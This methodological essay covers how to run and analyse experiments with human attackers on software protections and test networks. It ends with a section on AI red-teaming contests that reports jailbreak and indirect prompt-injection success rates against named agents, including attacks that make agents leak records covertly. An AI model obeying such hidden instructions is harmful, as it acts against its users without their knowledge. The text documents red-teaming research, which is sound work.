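The number of internet addresses is no better a measure. After the summer 2024 test, Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post's e-voting system* reported that 7,000 ethical hackers had been involved. The figure seems to come from the 6,923 addresses that Swiss Post recorded. But one person can use several addresses, and Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) counts only 146 addresses with more than 50 access attempts, about 2 per cent of the total. Even those addresses may not have belonged to the most serious attackers, since someone can spend weeks reading source code without contacting the server.

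We cannot calculate a success rate from a public challenge, even if somebody wins. The Aspire winner broke five of eight programs, but to estimate the share of attackers who could do this, we would need to know how many others seriously tried and for how long.

Swiss Post has since changed its approach. In its 2026 test, it let 20 selected testers examine the system in more detail, while keeping the public test open to anyone. Swiss Post (2026) confirmed six of 85 reports and paid about 38,000 francs. One finding was of high severity and one of medium, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Giving a few people deeper access makes up for some limits of a public test, and organisers can also ask a group of 20 how many hours they worked.

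### What to record and publish

An organiser who wants to learn from failed attacks has to collect information from people who have nothing to show for their work. As with hired attackers, the organiser needs to know each participant's experience and hours, including those of people who failed. The published results should also include:

- how many people registered, how many started, and how many worked for more than a few hours
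- which parts of the target they examined and what they tried
- why they stopped
- the full rules, including what participants knew about the target and which attacks were off limits

Some organisers already ask for part of this. In the standing challenges for Tigress, a tool for obfuscating programs, successful attackers have to describe their tools and techniques and estimate the hours they spent. In an earlier contest, the Hacker Challenge, which had 93 registrations, everyone who broke the protection and sent in a sufficient report received $500, according to the security blog Darknet. A partial break with a complete report earned $200. Paying everyone who succeeds, rather than only the winner, gives people a reason to continue after somebody else has broken the protection, so the organisers can compare several attacks on the same target.

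Neither contest's rules would lead someone whose attack failed to file a report. An organiser could pay a small fixed sum for a log of an unsuccessful attempt, but not an hourly rate, because people could exaggerate their hours. Planting a few flaws of known difficulty in different parts of the target would also help. If nobody reports the easy flaw planted in the vote-counting part, the lack of other findings there is very little evidence that the part is secure.

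### Who stays away

Fewer people may want to take part if organisers ask for more. The Grand Reverse Engineering Challenge reportedly offered $10,000 to reverse engineers who let researchers record their sessions, and drew the objection that this was too little for giving away one's techniques. The objection makes sense for professionals whose methods are worth more than the prize, because other people could copy those methods or design protections against them. Amateurs and students have less to lose, so this kind of contest may attract many people who can show how reverse engineers work in general, but few of those with the most valuable private methods.

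*reAnalyst* (2024) describes a system called RevEngE that saves screenshots, keystrokes, mouse clicks and lists of running programs, whatever tools the person uses. By contrast, the research centre EURECOM runs an online study of reverse engineering that, according to its *Study description*, collects none of this and lets people use a pseudonym. This approach should put off fewer people, but the researchers learn less about how each person worked.

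Legal conditions also affect who takes part. Swiss Post's agreement for reading the source code was open only to individuals acting on their own responsibility, not as employees, so a security company could not assign its staff to the work, and a university researcher might have had to do it as a private person. Criminals also have reasons to stay away, especially if they have to reveal their identity to collect a prize, as in the Aspire challenge. The Hacker Challenge avoided this by paying people anonymously.

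Organisers could offer a basic prize to participants who refuse to be recorded and a much larger prize to those who agree. If the people who refuse break the target faster, the recorded sessions probably underestimate what the best attackers can do.

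## Fitting the target and the training to the participants

To test an obfuscation on students who have never used a disassembler, researchers can hand out source code instead of a compiled program, keep the program short enough to read in an hour and leave out every other protection. The task then requires few of the skills that set experts apart, so experts might well get similar results, but the target no longer resembles anything an expert would attack for money.

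Zhang and colleagues found this trade-off throughout the student experiments they reviewed. Researchers had worked hard to make their results depend less on who took part, but the results then depended more on an artificial setting.

A simple target can therefore make students good stand-ins for experts without showing how well a defence would protect a real product. Suppose an obfuscation doubles the time that both students and experts need to attack a 100-line program. Skill and treatment don't interact, so the students are good stand-ins for experts attacking that program. In a product of 300,000 lines, the same obfuscation might add ten minutes to a month of work, or a week if it also caused the experts' decompiler to fail.

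### How simple the targets have been

The student experiments that reported length in lines of source code used programs of 6 to 1,873 lines. The smallest application in the Aspire project was more than three times as long as the longest of these. In seven of the nine student experiments with obfuscated programs, the participants worked on source code.

Viticchié and colleagues defended this choice in their space-game experiment as a worst case for the defender, because it assumes the attacker has already reconstructed the source code almost perfectly. This is reasonable for a protection that would survive such a reconstruction, but it rules out testing the many commercial protections meant to prevent one, such as opaque predicates that make decompilers fail.

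Researchers have also restricted the tools. Mantovani and colleagues (2022) built a disassembler that ran in a web browser, showed one short block of instructions at a time and blurred the rest. This let them measure exactly how long people spent on each block, and nobody had an advantage from already knowing the tool. But the tool had no search function, which professionals use constantly. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same two programs to students with Ghidra, a full-featured disassembler and decompiler. They saw broadly similar patterns, with some differences in how people explored the code. They attribute those differences largely to the tool, though the participants were different too.

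Most experiments on students also used a single, simple protection, but vendors of commercial tools recommend combining several. According to De Sutter and colleagues, only three experiments with human attackers layered more than two protections on the same program. Of these, only the Aspire experiment had more than one outside attacker.

Research without human attackers has similar weaknesses. Of 305 papers on legitimate software that described their test programs, 159 used toy programs, such as a sorting routine or a prime number generator, and 90 of those papers used nothing else. De Sutter and colleagues accept toy programs for testing protections that work within a small piece of code, such as rewriting one arithmetic expression, but object to using them for protections that affect a whole program.

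### Four years of experiments at Ghent

Researchers can train students instead of simplifying the target until untrained students can manage it. Zhang and colleagues tried this from 2021 to 2024 in a 12-week master's course on software hacking and protection at Ghent University. The students had already studied C, operating systems and how processors execute instructions. In most weeks they prepared at home and then spent three hours in a lab using real attack tools. In the last two years, six labs used Ghidra and five used a debugger.

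The experiments took place in ordinary labs near the end of the course, and everyone did the same assignment whether or not they took part. Participants only had to install software that recorded their work and fill in a short questionnaire. Anyone who submitted a solution after a reasonable effort received a gift card.

| Year | Students in the course | Registered | Dropped out | Gift card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
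| 2021 | 54 | 17 (31%) | 7 | €50 |
| 2022 | 52 | 36 (69%) | 3 | €50 |
| 2023 | 30 | 30 (100%) | 1 | €100 |
| 2024 | 51 | 40 (78%) | 2 | €50 |

In 2021 the recording software slowed some students' machines, which may explain why so many dropped out. The researchers fixed this before the next year. They also suspect that money made a big difference to participation, because it fell when tax rules forced them to halve the gift card's value in 2024. However, the 2023 class was much smaller than the others, and four classes are too few to separate the effect of money from other differences between years.

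Students may feel they have to take part if their own professor is running the experiment. The Ghent team therefore arranged not to know who had agreed. Each participant received a random number, and a member of the teaching staff outside the research team handled the graded work. To hand out the gift cards, the researchers encrypted each one with a passcode its recipient had chosen, then published the files to the whole class. A few students still revealed their names, which the researchers disregarded, by opening the course website while the software was recording.

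Because of this secrecy, the researchers could not use grades to form groups of equal skill. From 2022 they held two rounds a week apart, each lasting three to four hours. In the first round, everyone attacked the same or very similar programs. The researchers sorted the students into skill groups by how many tasks they had solved and how quickly, then spread each skill group evenly across the treatments in the second round.

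This is a good design for researchers who can recruit the same people twice, because it measures the skill that the experiment requires. But the first round has to be suitably difficult, because if almost nobody solves anything, the researchers learn little about who is better.

Just before an experiment, the students also had a refresher on what they would face. In 2024, it covered typical patterns in decompiled code, how to correct Ghidra when it misread a jump, and how to remove false branches. Such training can steer students towards particular methods. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable if professionals would behave in the same way and the researchers publish the training material. But the experiment then tests the protection against people who know what to look for, so it may understate how long the protection would delay an attacker who has never seen anything like it.

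### What the Ghent students attacked

The targets changed a lot over the four years:

| Round | Target | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Small programs that check licence keys (134 to 155 lines) | Find another valid key | Too few participants for strong conclusions |
| 2022, first | Two small key checkers, then a licence check inside the database engine sqlite (over 1 million lines) | Find the keys, then tell real checks from decoys | Licence check too complex for the lab |
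| 2022, second | Licence check inside a program that solves logic problems (52,000 lines) | Tell real checks from decoys | Licence check too complex for the lab |
| 2023, first | The two programs from Mantovani and colleagues (146 and 207 lines) | Find the input that leads to "success" | Patterns similar to the original study |
| 2023, second | Simpler licence check inside the same logic program | Tell real checks from decoys | Too few students finished |
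| 2024, first | Four versions of a small Linux utility with a key check (786 lines) | Find the keys | Harder than the pilots had suggested |
| 2024, second | Three programs that process lists of numbers (109 to 139 lines) | Find inputs that produce 42 | Some versions seemed harder, but no numerical comparison yet |

The sqlite target was the most ambitious. Its licence check ran several tests on a key and kept a hidden record of any failure, using data structures like those elsewhere in the program. Some tests were decoys that did not affect the result. Students had to find the hidden record and work out which tests were real, without trying large numbers of keys.

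The task was less like attacking a commercial product than the million lines suggest, because the students received a description of the licence check and hints on how to find it in the database engine. For the second round in 2022, the researchers also provided the source code of every check and labelled the relevant parts of the compiled program. The task was still too hard, mainly because of the licence check itself rather than the size of the program. Simplifying the check in 2023 did not help enough.

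In all, 123 students registered and 110 stayed to the end, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a numerical comparison of protections from any of the four years. The recordings helped them develop their analysis software, and they showed that pseudonymous experiments can work in a graded course.

They conclude that a small change can turn a task that is too simple for students into one that is impossibly hard. The Ghent team had set out to test advanced protections in large programs, but by 2024 it was using programs about as short as those in earlier studies, although the students were attacking compiled code with more advanced obfuscation. Twelve weeks of training may therefore be enough to prepare students to attack short programs of this kind, but not a realistic product in an afternoon.

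### Giving participants one step of a longer attack

Real attacks consist of many steps, with wrong guesses and dead ends between them. Students may be able to do one of these steps even if they could never complete the whole attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend building the experiment around such a step:

1. Choose a step that the protection is meant to make harder. If an obfuscation hides how data moves through a program, participants should have to trace data.
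2. Do the earlier steps for them. Disassemblers let attackers save names and comments as they work, so researchers can supply a file that already contains the notes an expert would have made by that point.
3. Provide any small tools that a professional would already have. The Ghent students received a script for testing whether an expression from the program always gives the same value, as an opaque predicate does.
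4. Set a goal that ends with the step. The students had to identify the real licence checks but did not have to disable them.
5. Forbid methods that would bypass the protection, and report these restrictions with the results.

This also makes it easier to detect an effect. Suppose the earlier steps take people very different amounts of time, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, while the step of interest has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If the two times are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

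√(40² + 20²) ≈ 45 minutes.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d minutes between two groups, researchers need roughly 16s²/d² people in each group, where s is the standard deviation. If the protection adds 20 minutes, they need about 80 people per group to detect it in the total time but only 16 to detect it in the time for the step alone. A single course could supply 32 students but probably not 160. If researchers have detailed recordings, they can instead let participants do the earlier steps and subtract the time those steps took.

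An experiment can support conclusions only about the task its participants performed. For example, it might show that an obfuscation doubles the time trained students need to tell real checks from decoys by reading the code, but it could not show how long the product would withstand attack, or whether a real attacker would bother to tell the checks apart.

Researchers need to choose carefully which methods to forbid. Zhang and colleagues argue that a target with few protections has shortcuts that the other layers of a commercial product would block, so researchers can forbid participants to use them. This is fair only if those layers would stop an attacker. If they would cause just a short delay, the rule makes the protection being tested look stronger than it is.

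Testing a single attack step suits a single protection, because most protections are designed to obstruct particular steps, but it is much less suitable for layered protections. One layer may hide the clues needed to attack another, or leave open a route that avoids both, and participants can discover this only if they are free to plan the attack. Zhang and colleagues consider a realistic combination of advanced protections infeasible in a student lab because it would take too much time and strategic thinking.

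Researchers also cannot use this method to find out which strategies experts prefer, because participants are told which strategy to follow. Nor can they estimate the length of a whole attack by adding up the times for separate steps, because the sum would leave out the time spent deciding what to do next and recovering from mistakes. Tests of AI models have a similar problem. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* was designed for models that often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or correct their own errors.

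### Checking the target before the experiment

Researchers usually apply a protection to source code and then compile it, which can change the protection participants face. In the second round of 2023, the source code of the Ghent target contained 10 checks. The compiler copied them into several places to make the program faster, so the finished version contained 38. The researchers noticed only during the experiment, when the students were frustrated and had already put in a lot of work.

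Compilers can also make a target too easy. If a compiler detects that an opaque predicate always gives the same result, it may remove the branch that never runs, and with it part of the treatment. Researchers may also forget to strip out names and debugging information. They should therefore inspect the final program in the same versions of the tools that participants will use.

Features meant to help participants can create unintended shortcuts. The Ghent programs displayed an error message if a key had the wrong format, so that students would not waste time on trivial mistakes. But an attacker can search for the text of the message, find the code that prints it and see from there where the program stores the key. It is worth asking a skilled colleague to ignore the instructions and break the target as quickly as possible.

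Skilled colleagues are much less useful for judging difficulty. Before the 2024 experiments, PhD students and postdocs from the research group tried out possible targets. Several did not work on software protection, but all had experience with low-level software and understood code that manipulates individual bits far better than the average master's student. The pilots therefore did not reveal how hard the tasks were.

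Volunteers from the previous year's course would be a better choice, provided they are not just its keenest students. Even a small pilot can reveal a task that is much too hard. If half of the eventual participants could solve a task, five similar people would all fail it only about 3 per cent of the time.

One pilot may not be enough. In *"Sorry for bugging you so much." Exploring Developers' Behavior Towards Privacy-Compliant Implementation* (2025), student assistants could not finish the programming tasks in three hours. The researchers raised the limit to five hours and wrote some of the code unrelated to privacy themselves. Participants in a second pilot, who included working developers, still ran out of time. The researchers then stated more clearly when each task was complete, so that participants would not spend time on unnecessary features.

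Pilots can also show that two tasks are not equally hard, which matters if each participant does one task with a protection and another without it. For *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), researchers piloted their materials on 13 people from the same population as the main study. They found that their two programming tasks differed too much in complexity and scope, and replaced both.

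### What test networks leave out

Researchers who build a network as a target also have to simulate the people who would log in, open files and answer emails in a real company. Without users, an attacker has nobody to deceive and no ordinary traffic to hide in. *Realistic simulation of users for IT systems in cyber ranges* (2021) warns that the lack of user activity biases the data from simulated networks and makes these networks much less credible for studying attackers.

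Many simulated networks, or cyber ranges, were built for training and never had a team to carry out ordinary, harmless activity. In *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020), 67 per cent of the ranges surveyed had only teams of attackers and defenders, and another 9 per cent added a team for harmless activity.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tried to make the Tularosa network look like one in everyday use. They created 130 user accounts, 15 of them for administrators, and divided them among departments such as sales and human resources. They added files to the accounts, and staff worked on the network beforehand to fill its logs. Attackers could find convincing traces of activity, but the network had no real users.

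Simulated users can fill part of this gap. The platform in *ACTING* (2026) has software that browses the web, creates files and responds to deceptive messages according to a profile, such as that of a basic or advanced computer user. This lets participants include deception in their attacks. But the designers decide how easily the simulated users are fooled, so the experiment cannot show how often the same trick would work on real employees.

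A lack of defenders can matter just as much. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that Britain's AI Security Institute stopped relying on public hacking puzzles to test AI models and built its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and did not represent defensive monitoring well. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a later target, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. This network still has no active defenders, according to the blog *Security Jujitsu*.

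In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacked networks while other AI agents watched for intrusions and responded to them. The defenders reduced the attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the scenario. The experiments used only a few scenarios and no human attackers, so they do not show how much a defender would hinder a person. But they suggest that success on an undefended network poorly predicts success on a defended one. Researchers who add defenders should have them follow the same rules for every participant, or differences between defenders could be mistaken for effects of the treatment.

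Most test networks also contain flaws that the researchers planted. These ensure that the task is possible, but participants then know there is a way in, so they have one more reason to persist where a mass attacker would move on. They may also guess which flaws a researcher would be likely to plant. One remedy is to include some targets without a planted flaw and tell participants in advance that not every target has one. The researchers can then see how long people persist when success is uncertain.

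## Setting the time limit and counting unfinished attacks

Researchers usually give participants only a few hours, however persistent they may be. De Sutter and colleagues listed 21 papers on human performance, of which 14 give a duration. Nine of these describe experiments lasting one to four hours, and only five describe experiments lasting a working day or longer.

Even five is an overcount, because two of these papers describe the same experiment, the month of work by Aspire's hired teams, and a third describes four people working for 40 hours on something other than reverse engineering. The other two experiments lasted 12 hours with five participants and 72 hours with 15. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues mention that reverse engineering the internet-calling program Skype took many months.

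Zhang and colleagues count experiments instead of papers and use half a working day as the cutoff for a long experiment. Of their 25 experiments, 9 were long, 13 were shorter and 3 had no reported duration. Participants had more than a day in only two. The two reviews also disagree about individual experiments. One from 2021 lasted 12 hours according to the survey and 24 hours according to the later review. For another, from 2007, the survey lists 80 minutes, while the review lists 320 minutes and 24 hours.

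Zhang and colleagues explain that the duration they list can be a time limit, the researchers' expected time for a task, or the average or longest time participants needed, depending on what the original paper reported. A reader who sees "2 hours" therefore can't tell whether everyone finished within two hours or the researchers stopped them.

### What attackers cannot do in an afternoon

An attacker with four hours must start almost at once, using the tools and ideas they already have. A wrong guess that takes two hours to disprove uses up half the session, and a participant who would have recovered the next morning counts as a failure. The Aspire teams, by contrast, had a month to build tools and recover from failed approaches.

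A short limit can also lead researchers to measure a different method from the one a real attacker would use. Suppose a program has 50 protected functions. An attacker can remove the protection by hand in 3 hours per function, or spend 20 hours writing a tool that removes it everywhere. A professional attacking the whole program would write the tool and finish in 20 hours instead of 150. In a 4-hour experiment on one function, everyone works by hand, so the researchers learn nothing about how easily someone could automate the attack.

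Defences of very different strength can also look the same. For example, two defences might take an average of 40 and 400 hours to break, with a constant chance of success per hour. If ten people attack each defence for four hours, the chance that nobody succeeds is 37 per cent for the weaker one and 90 per cent for the stronger one. All 20 people could easily fail, and the researchers would then have no evidence that one defence was ten times as strong as the other. From ten failures against each defence, they could conclude only that breaking it probably takes at least 13 hours on average, which is the 40 hours of work divided by 3. Moneva and colleagues had this problem in their website experiment, where only one of 69 students succeeded.

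### Why timing only the successes is misleading

An attempt is censored if the time limit ends it before the attacker succeeds. If the limit was four hours, we know that the attacker would have needed more than four hours, but not how much more. Researchers who leave censored attempts out of the average lose the evidence about the slowest attackers, and the strongest defences produce the most censored attempts.

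Suppose ten people attack an unprotected program and ten others attack a protected version, with a limit of 4 hours:

| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average time of those who finished | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Total time of those who finished | 16 hours | 9 hours |
| Total time of those who did not finish | 8 hours | 28 hours |
| Total time of everyone | 24 hours | 37 hours |
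| Total time of everyone per success | 3 hours | 12.3 hours |

If we time only the successful attacks, the protection seems to slow attackers by a factor of 1.5. This factor could not have exceeded 2, however strong the protection, because no successful attack can take longer than the 4-hour limit. If we divide all the hours spent, including those on unfinished attacks, by the number of successes, the factor is about 4.

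The second method gives the average solving time on the assumption that everyone in a group succeeds at the same constant rate, r, per hour. The likelihood of a success at time t is then r e^(−rt), and the chance that someone is still working at the limit L is e^(−rL). For a group with d successes in H hours of work, multiplying these terms together gives

r^d × e^(−rH),

which is largest when r = d/H. The average solving time is 1/r, so the best estimate is H/d.

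This estimate is rough, because its precision depends on the number of successes, not the number of participants. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

√(1/8 + 1/3) ≈ 0.68,

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to about 15. The protection might hardly slow attackers at all, or it might slow them far more than fourfold.

The choice of method also affects results from real data. In the space-game experiment by Viticchié and colleagues, students spent on average only 5 per cent longer on the version with eight small pieces on a server than on the unprotected version. But the total time per success rose by 82 per cent, from 105 to 191 minutes.

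### Wrong answers and missing attempts

Ceccato and colleagues may have underestimated how much renaming slowed the master's students in the car-game experiments, because they timed only correct answers. Their efficiency measure includes failures, but a student who failed both tasks scored zero whether they gave up after five minutes or worked for an hour.

The researchers in these experiments tested the altered programs only afterwards, so some failures were probably wrong solutions that students handed in thinking they had succeeded, rather than attempts that ran out of time. A real cheat who noticed that the car was still using fuel would have tried again.

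If a student hands in a wrong solution after 10 minutes, treating the attempt as censored at that point assumes the student would have been as likely to succeed afterwards as those still working. This is doubtful, because someone who mistakes a failed attack for a successful one may be less skilled than the others.

Some attempts may be missing from the results. In the experiment comparing the two obfuscations, 13 master's students in Trento succeeded in 15 of 20 recorded attack attempts, or 75 per cent. Each student had two attack tasks in each of two sessions, so there could have been 52 attempts. The students gave 47 of a possible 52 answers to the questions about the code.

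The attack tasks seem to have come last, so many students may have run out of time before handing in a solution. If all the missing attempts were failures, the success rate would be 29 per cent. But in a questionnaire afterwards, these students tended to agree that they had had enough time. Perhaps some gave up or missed a session.

The bachelor's students in London also tended to agree that they had enough time, although they solved only 2 of 38 attack tasks. Researchers should therefore not rely on participants' opinions to judge whether a time limit was long enough.

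### Survival curves without a constant rate

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to analyse how long patients survive, does not require a constant rate. It estimates the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded at each point in time. Whenever someone succeeds, researchers multiply the current share by

1 − d/n,

where n is the number of people still attacking just before that moment and d is the number who succeed at it.

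This method requires the time of each success. Suppose the eight successes on the unprotected program came after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 hours, and the three on the protected program after 2.5, 3 and 3.5 hours. These times fit the averages in the example. In the protected group, the first success reduces the share who have not yet succeeded to 9/10, the second multiplies it by 8/9 and the third by 7/8, which leaves 7/10.

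| Time since start | Not yet successful, unprotected | Not yet successful, protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 30% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 70% |

The estimated median time is 2 hours for the unprotected program. For the protected one, we know only that it is more than 4 hours, because the share of unfinished attacks never falls to 50 per cent.

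The area under each curve is the average time people spent attacking before they succeeded or reached the limit. It is 2.4 hours for the unprotected program and 3.7 hours for the protected one, so the protection delayed attackers by an average of 1.3 hours within the 4-hour limit. This figure is less impressive than a fourfold delay, but it does not require guessing what would have happened after the experiment ended.

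Researchers can compare the curves with a log-rank test. At each success, this test compares each group's successes with the number we would expect if both groups had the same chance of succeeding at that moment. In the example, it gives p = 0.01. Fisher's exact test, which Ceccato and colleagues used to compare success rates, gives p = 0.07 because it doesn't use how long each success took.

If everyone stays until the limit, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is simply the share of people who have not yet succeeded. The method is more useful when people stop at different times. Suppose a computer fault forces one of the seven unsuccessful people in the protected group to leave after an hour. Only nine people are then still attacking when the first success occurs, so the final share is

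8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 67 per cent.

This is reasonable if the fault could have happened to anyone. But a person who leaves because they are stuck was probably less likely to succeed than those who stay. If so, treating both kinds of departure alike would make the protection look weaker than it is. Researchers can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation as if everyone who gave up had kept trying until the limit and failed.

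### Whether attackers succeed at a constant rate

The constant rate is a common assumption in reliability engineering, where it describes how often a system fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* tentatively applied the same approach to security, comparing a breach to a system failure. The next step was to collect data from real people attacking a system. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, reported a pilot experiment by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and City University in London.

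In a later experiment, described in *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded what they did. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to propose that an attack has three phases:

1. In the learning phase, attackers are unlikely to succeed, and a breach is mostly luck.
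2. In the standard attack phase, they are much more likely to succeed. The times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the rate were constant.
3. In the innovative attack phase, the chance of success falls again, presumably because attackers have used up the known methods and have to invent new ones.

Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply to security. But their data support a constant rate only in the middle phase, and they offered the three phases as a hypothesis. They also measured the time between breaches, whereas in most experiments on software protection each participant has to break a target only once, so the time spent learning matters more. If the protection is new, there may be no standard attacks to try, and participants might go straight from learning to inventing their own.

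Assuming a constant success rate can lead to large errors if the experiment covers only one phase of an attack. Suppose attackers succeed at a rate of one per 100 hours during their first 10 hours, while they are learning, and one per 5 hours after that. They need about 14 hours on average to succeed. But a four-hour experiment covers only the learning phase, so dividing the total hours by the number of successes would give an estimate of about 100 hours.

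A short experiment can also underestimate how long attacks take. Suppose each attacker averages one success per 5 hours of work until they run out of known methods after 8 hours, and one per 500 hours after that. From a four-hour experiment, we would estimate an average time to success of 5 hours and expect almost everyone to succeed within a 40-hour week, but 19 per cent would not.

Differences in skill have a similar effect even if each person's chance of success per hour stays constant. The best attackers tend to succeed first, so the people still working after a few hours are less likely to succeed in the next hour than the whole group was in the first hour.

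McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, combined three processes in a model that accounts for the attacker's skill and the known weaknesses the attacker can see. They used it to estimate how much security measures would reduce the risk to an industrial control system. The model describes an attack more plausibly than a single rate for everyone does, but researchers would still need data from long attacks to know whether its estimates are right.

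In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), Hannes Holm tested whether real intrusions occur at a constant rate, as an exponential distribution implies. The data covered all detected intrusions on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first intrusion significantly better than an exponential one, and a log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better. Both allow for more very long waits than an exponential distribution does. Intrusions also tended to come closer together as a computer suffered more of them.

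Holm's data measure how long a computer went without a detected intrusion, including periods when perhaps nobody was attacking it, so they do not show how one attacker's chance of success changes during an attack. The long waits might come from computers that were better maintained or used more carefully. But the data show that researchers should not assume times are exponentially distributed without checking, even when they have a large sample.

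The choice of distribution makes an enormous difference when researchers extrapolate from hours to weeks. In the example, 70 per cent of people attacking the protected program had not succeeded after 4 hours. An exponential curve through this point is e^(−0.089t), where t is the time in hours. A Pareto curve that starts at 1 hour and passes through the same point is t^(−0.257). They lead to these predictions:

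| Hours of work | Not yet successful, exponential | Not yet successful, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
| 40 | 3% | 39% |
| 160 | Less than 0.0001% | 27% |

Under the exponential curve, practically everyone would break the protection within a month of full-time work, while under the Pareto curve more than a quarter would not. The success rate at 4 hours fits both curves equally well, and three solving times are far too few to show which is closer to the truth. Even a very large four-hour experiment could not rule out that people would start succeeding faster or slower on the second day.

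### Choosing a limit

A pilot should show what share of participants finish, and for a comparison this share matters most in the group with the stronger defence. If solving times are roughly exponential, researchers need about

16 / (ln k)²

successes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one defence takes k times as long to break as the other. This is about 33 successes per group for a doubling and about 8 for a fourfold difference. If a quarter of participants finish, researchers need 132 people in a group to get 33 successes. If a longer limit allows three-quarters to finish, they need only 44.

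If the success rate were constant, 400 hours of work would be equally useful from 100 people for four hours each or 10 people for 40 hours each, except that each person can succeed only once. In practice, the 100 people spend much of their time learning the same things about the target, whereas the 10 get much further but may not be typical. Short sessions are therefore better for comparing defences on a single step that participants already know how to do. Estimating how long a product will survive requires longer sessions, even if the researchers can then afford only a few people.

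The Ghent experiments showed that pilot participants have to be similar to those in the main experiment. It is also better to test the time limit on both the protected and unprotected versions of the program, since almost no one may succeed against the protected version within a limit that suits the unprotected one.

Participants who know the time limit will probably plan around it. Someone with four hours has little reason to start writing a tool that takes 20 hours, and may try risky shortcuts near the end. Researchers usually have to tell participants how long a session lasts, but can ask them afterwards what they would have done with another week. The answers can reveal methods that the limit prevented, though not whether those methods would have worked.

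### Getting more from unfinished attacks

Researchers learn more from a censored attempt if they record intermediate steps. In an attack on a licence check, they might record when a participant finds the check, identifies where the program stores the key and produces a working key. They can then plot a survival curve for each step. If most people find the check quickly in both the protected and unprotected versions but then get stuck on the protected one, the researchers know that the protection delays the later steps, even if few people finish.

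Recording the start and end times of tasks automatically is better than asking participants for them. Zhang and colleagues found that most researchers in the student experiments relied on written reports, which often included these times. Only Viticchié and colleagues, in their space-game experiment, discussed the possibility that such times are inaccurate. A five-minute error hardly matters in a month-long attack, but it is longer than the average time Ceccato and colleagues recorded for some tasks.

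Researchers should also let participants check whether an attack works, so that someone with a wrong solution can continue, as a real attacker would. For example, a program that accepts or rejects a key provides this check automatically. This works only if participants cannot succeed by trying many answers.

Researchers can test an extrapolation by paying a random sample of the unsuccessful participants to continue for another week. If a constant rate predicts that nearly all of them will finish and only half do, it overstates how quickly people succeed. The sample has to be random because people who volunteer for another week are likely to be those who think they are close to a solution.

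Researchers should publish the time limit next to every success rate, since 30 per cent in one hour and 30 per cent in a month are very different results. They should also include one line for each attempt, giving the time it ended and whether the participant succeeded, reached the limit, gave up or left for another reason. This takes half a page for 20 people and lets other researchers draw the survival curves.

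## People who test AI models by attacking them

In AI red-teaming, people try to make an AI model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Some look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Others attack agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and try to make them act against their users.

AI red-teaming exercises vary even more than software experiments in how long they last and who takes part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. The exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), found so little agreement on what red-teaming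 involves that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater".

### Crowdworkers and open contests

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack the company's models. According to Feffer, Qian and colleagues, the workers' instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", with no examples, so they had to decide what to look for. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, visitors attacked models in 50-minute sessions, which is enough time to try a few ideas but hardly enough to develop one. Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest because the models and their safeguards have changed so much.

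In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a four-week contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. They could choose from 44 scenarios, such as making a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the number of successful attacks and partly for being fast or first. An AI system judged the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts.

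Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario. Attacks hidden in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for messages sent to the agent directly.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week successor competition that tested only attacks using hidden instructions. It had 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

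Those models are already out of date, and Gray Swan keeps repeating the contest with newer ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, as well as a three-week bounty with large prizes, which the company behind the Beam model is helping to fund.

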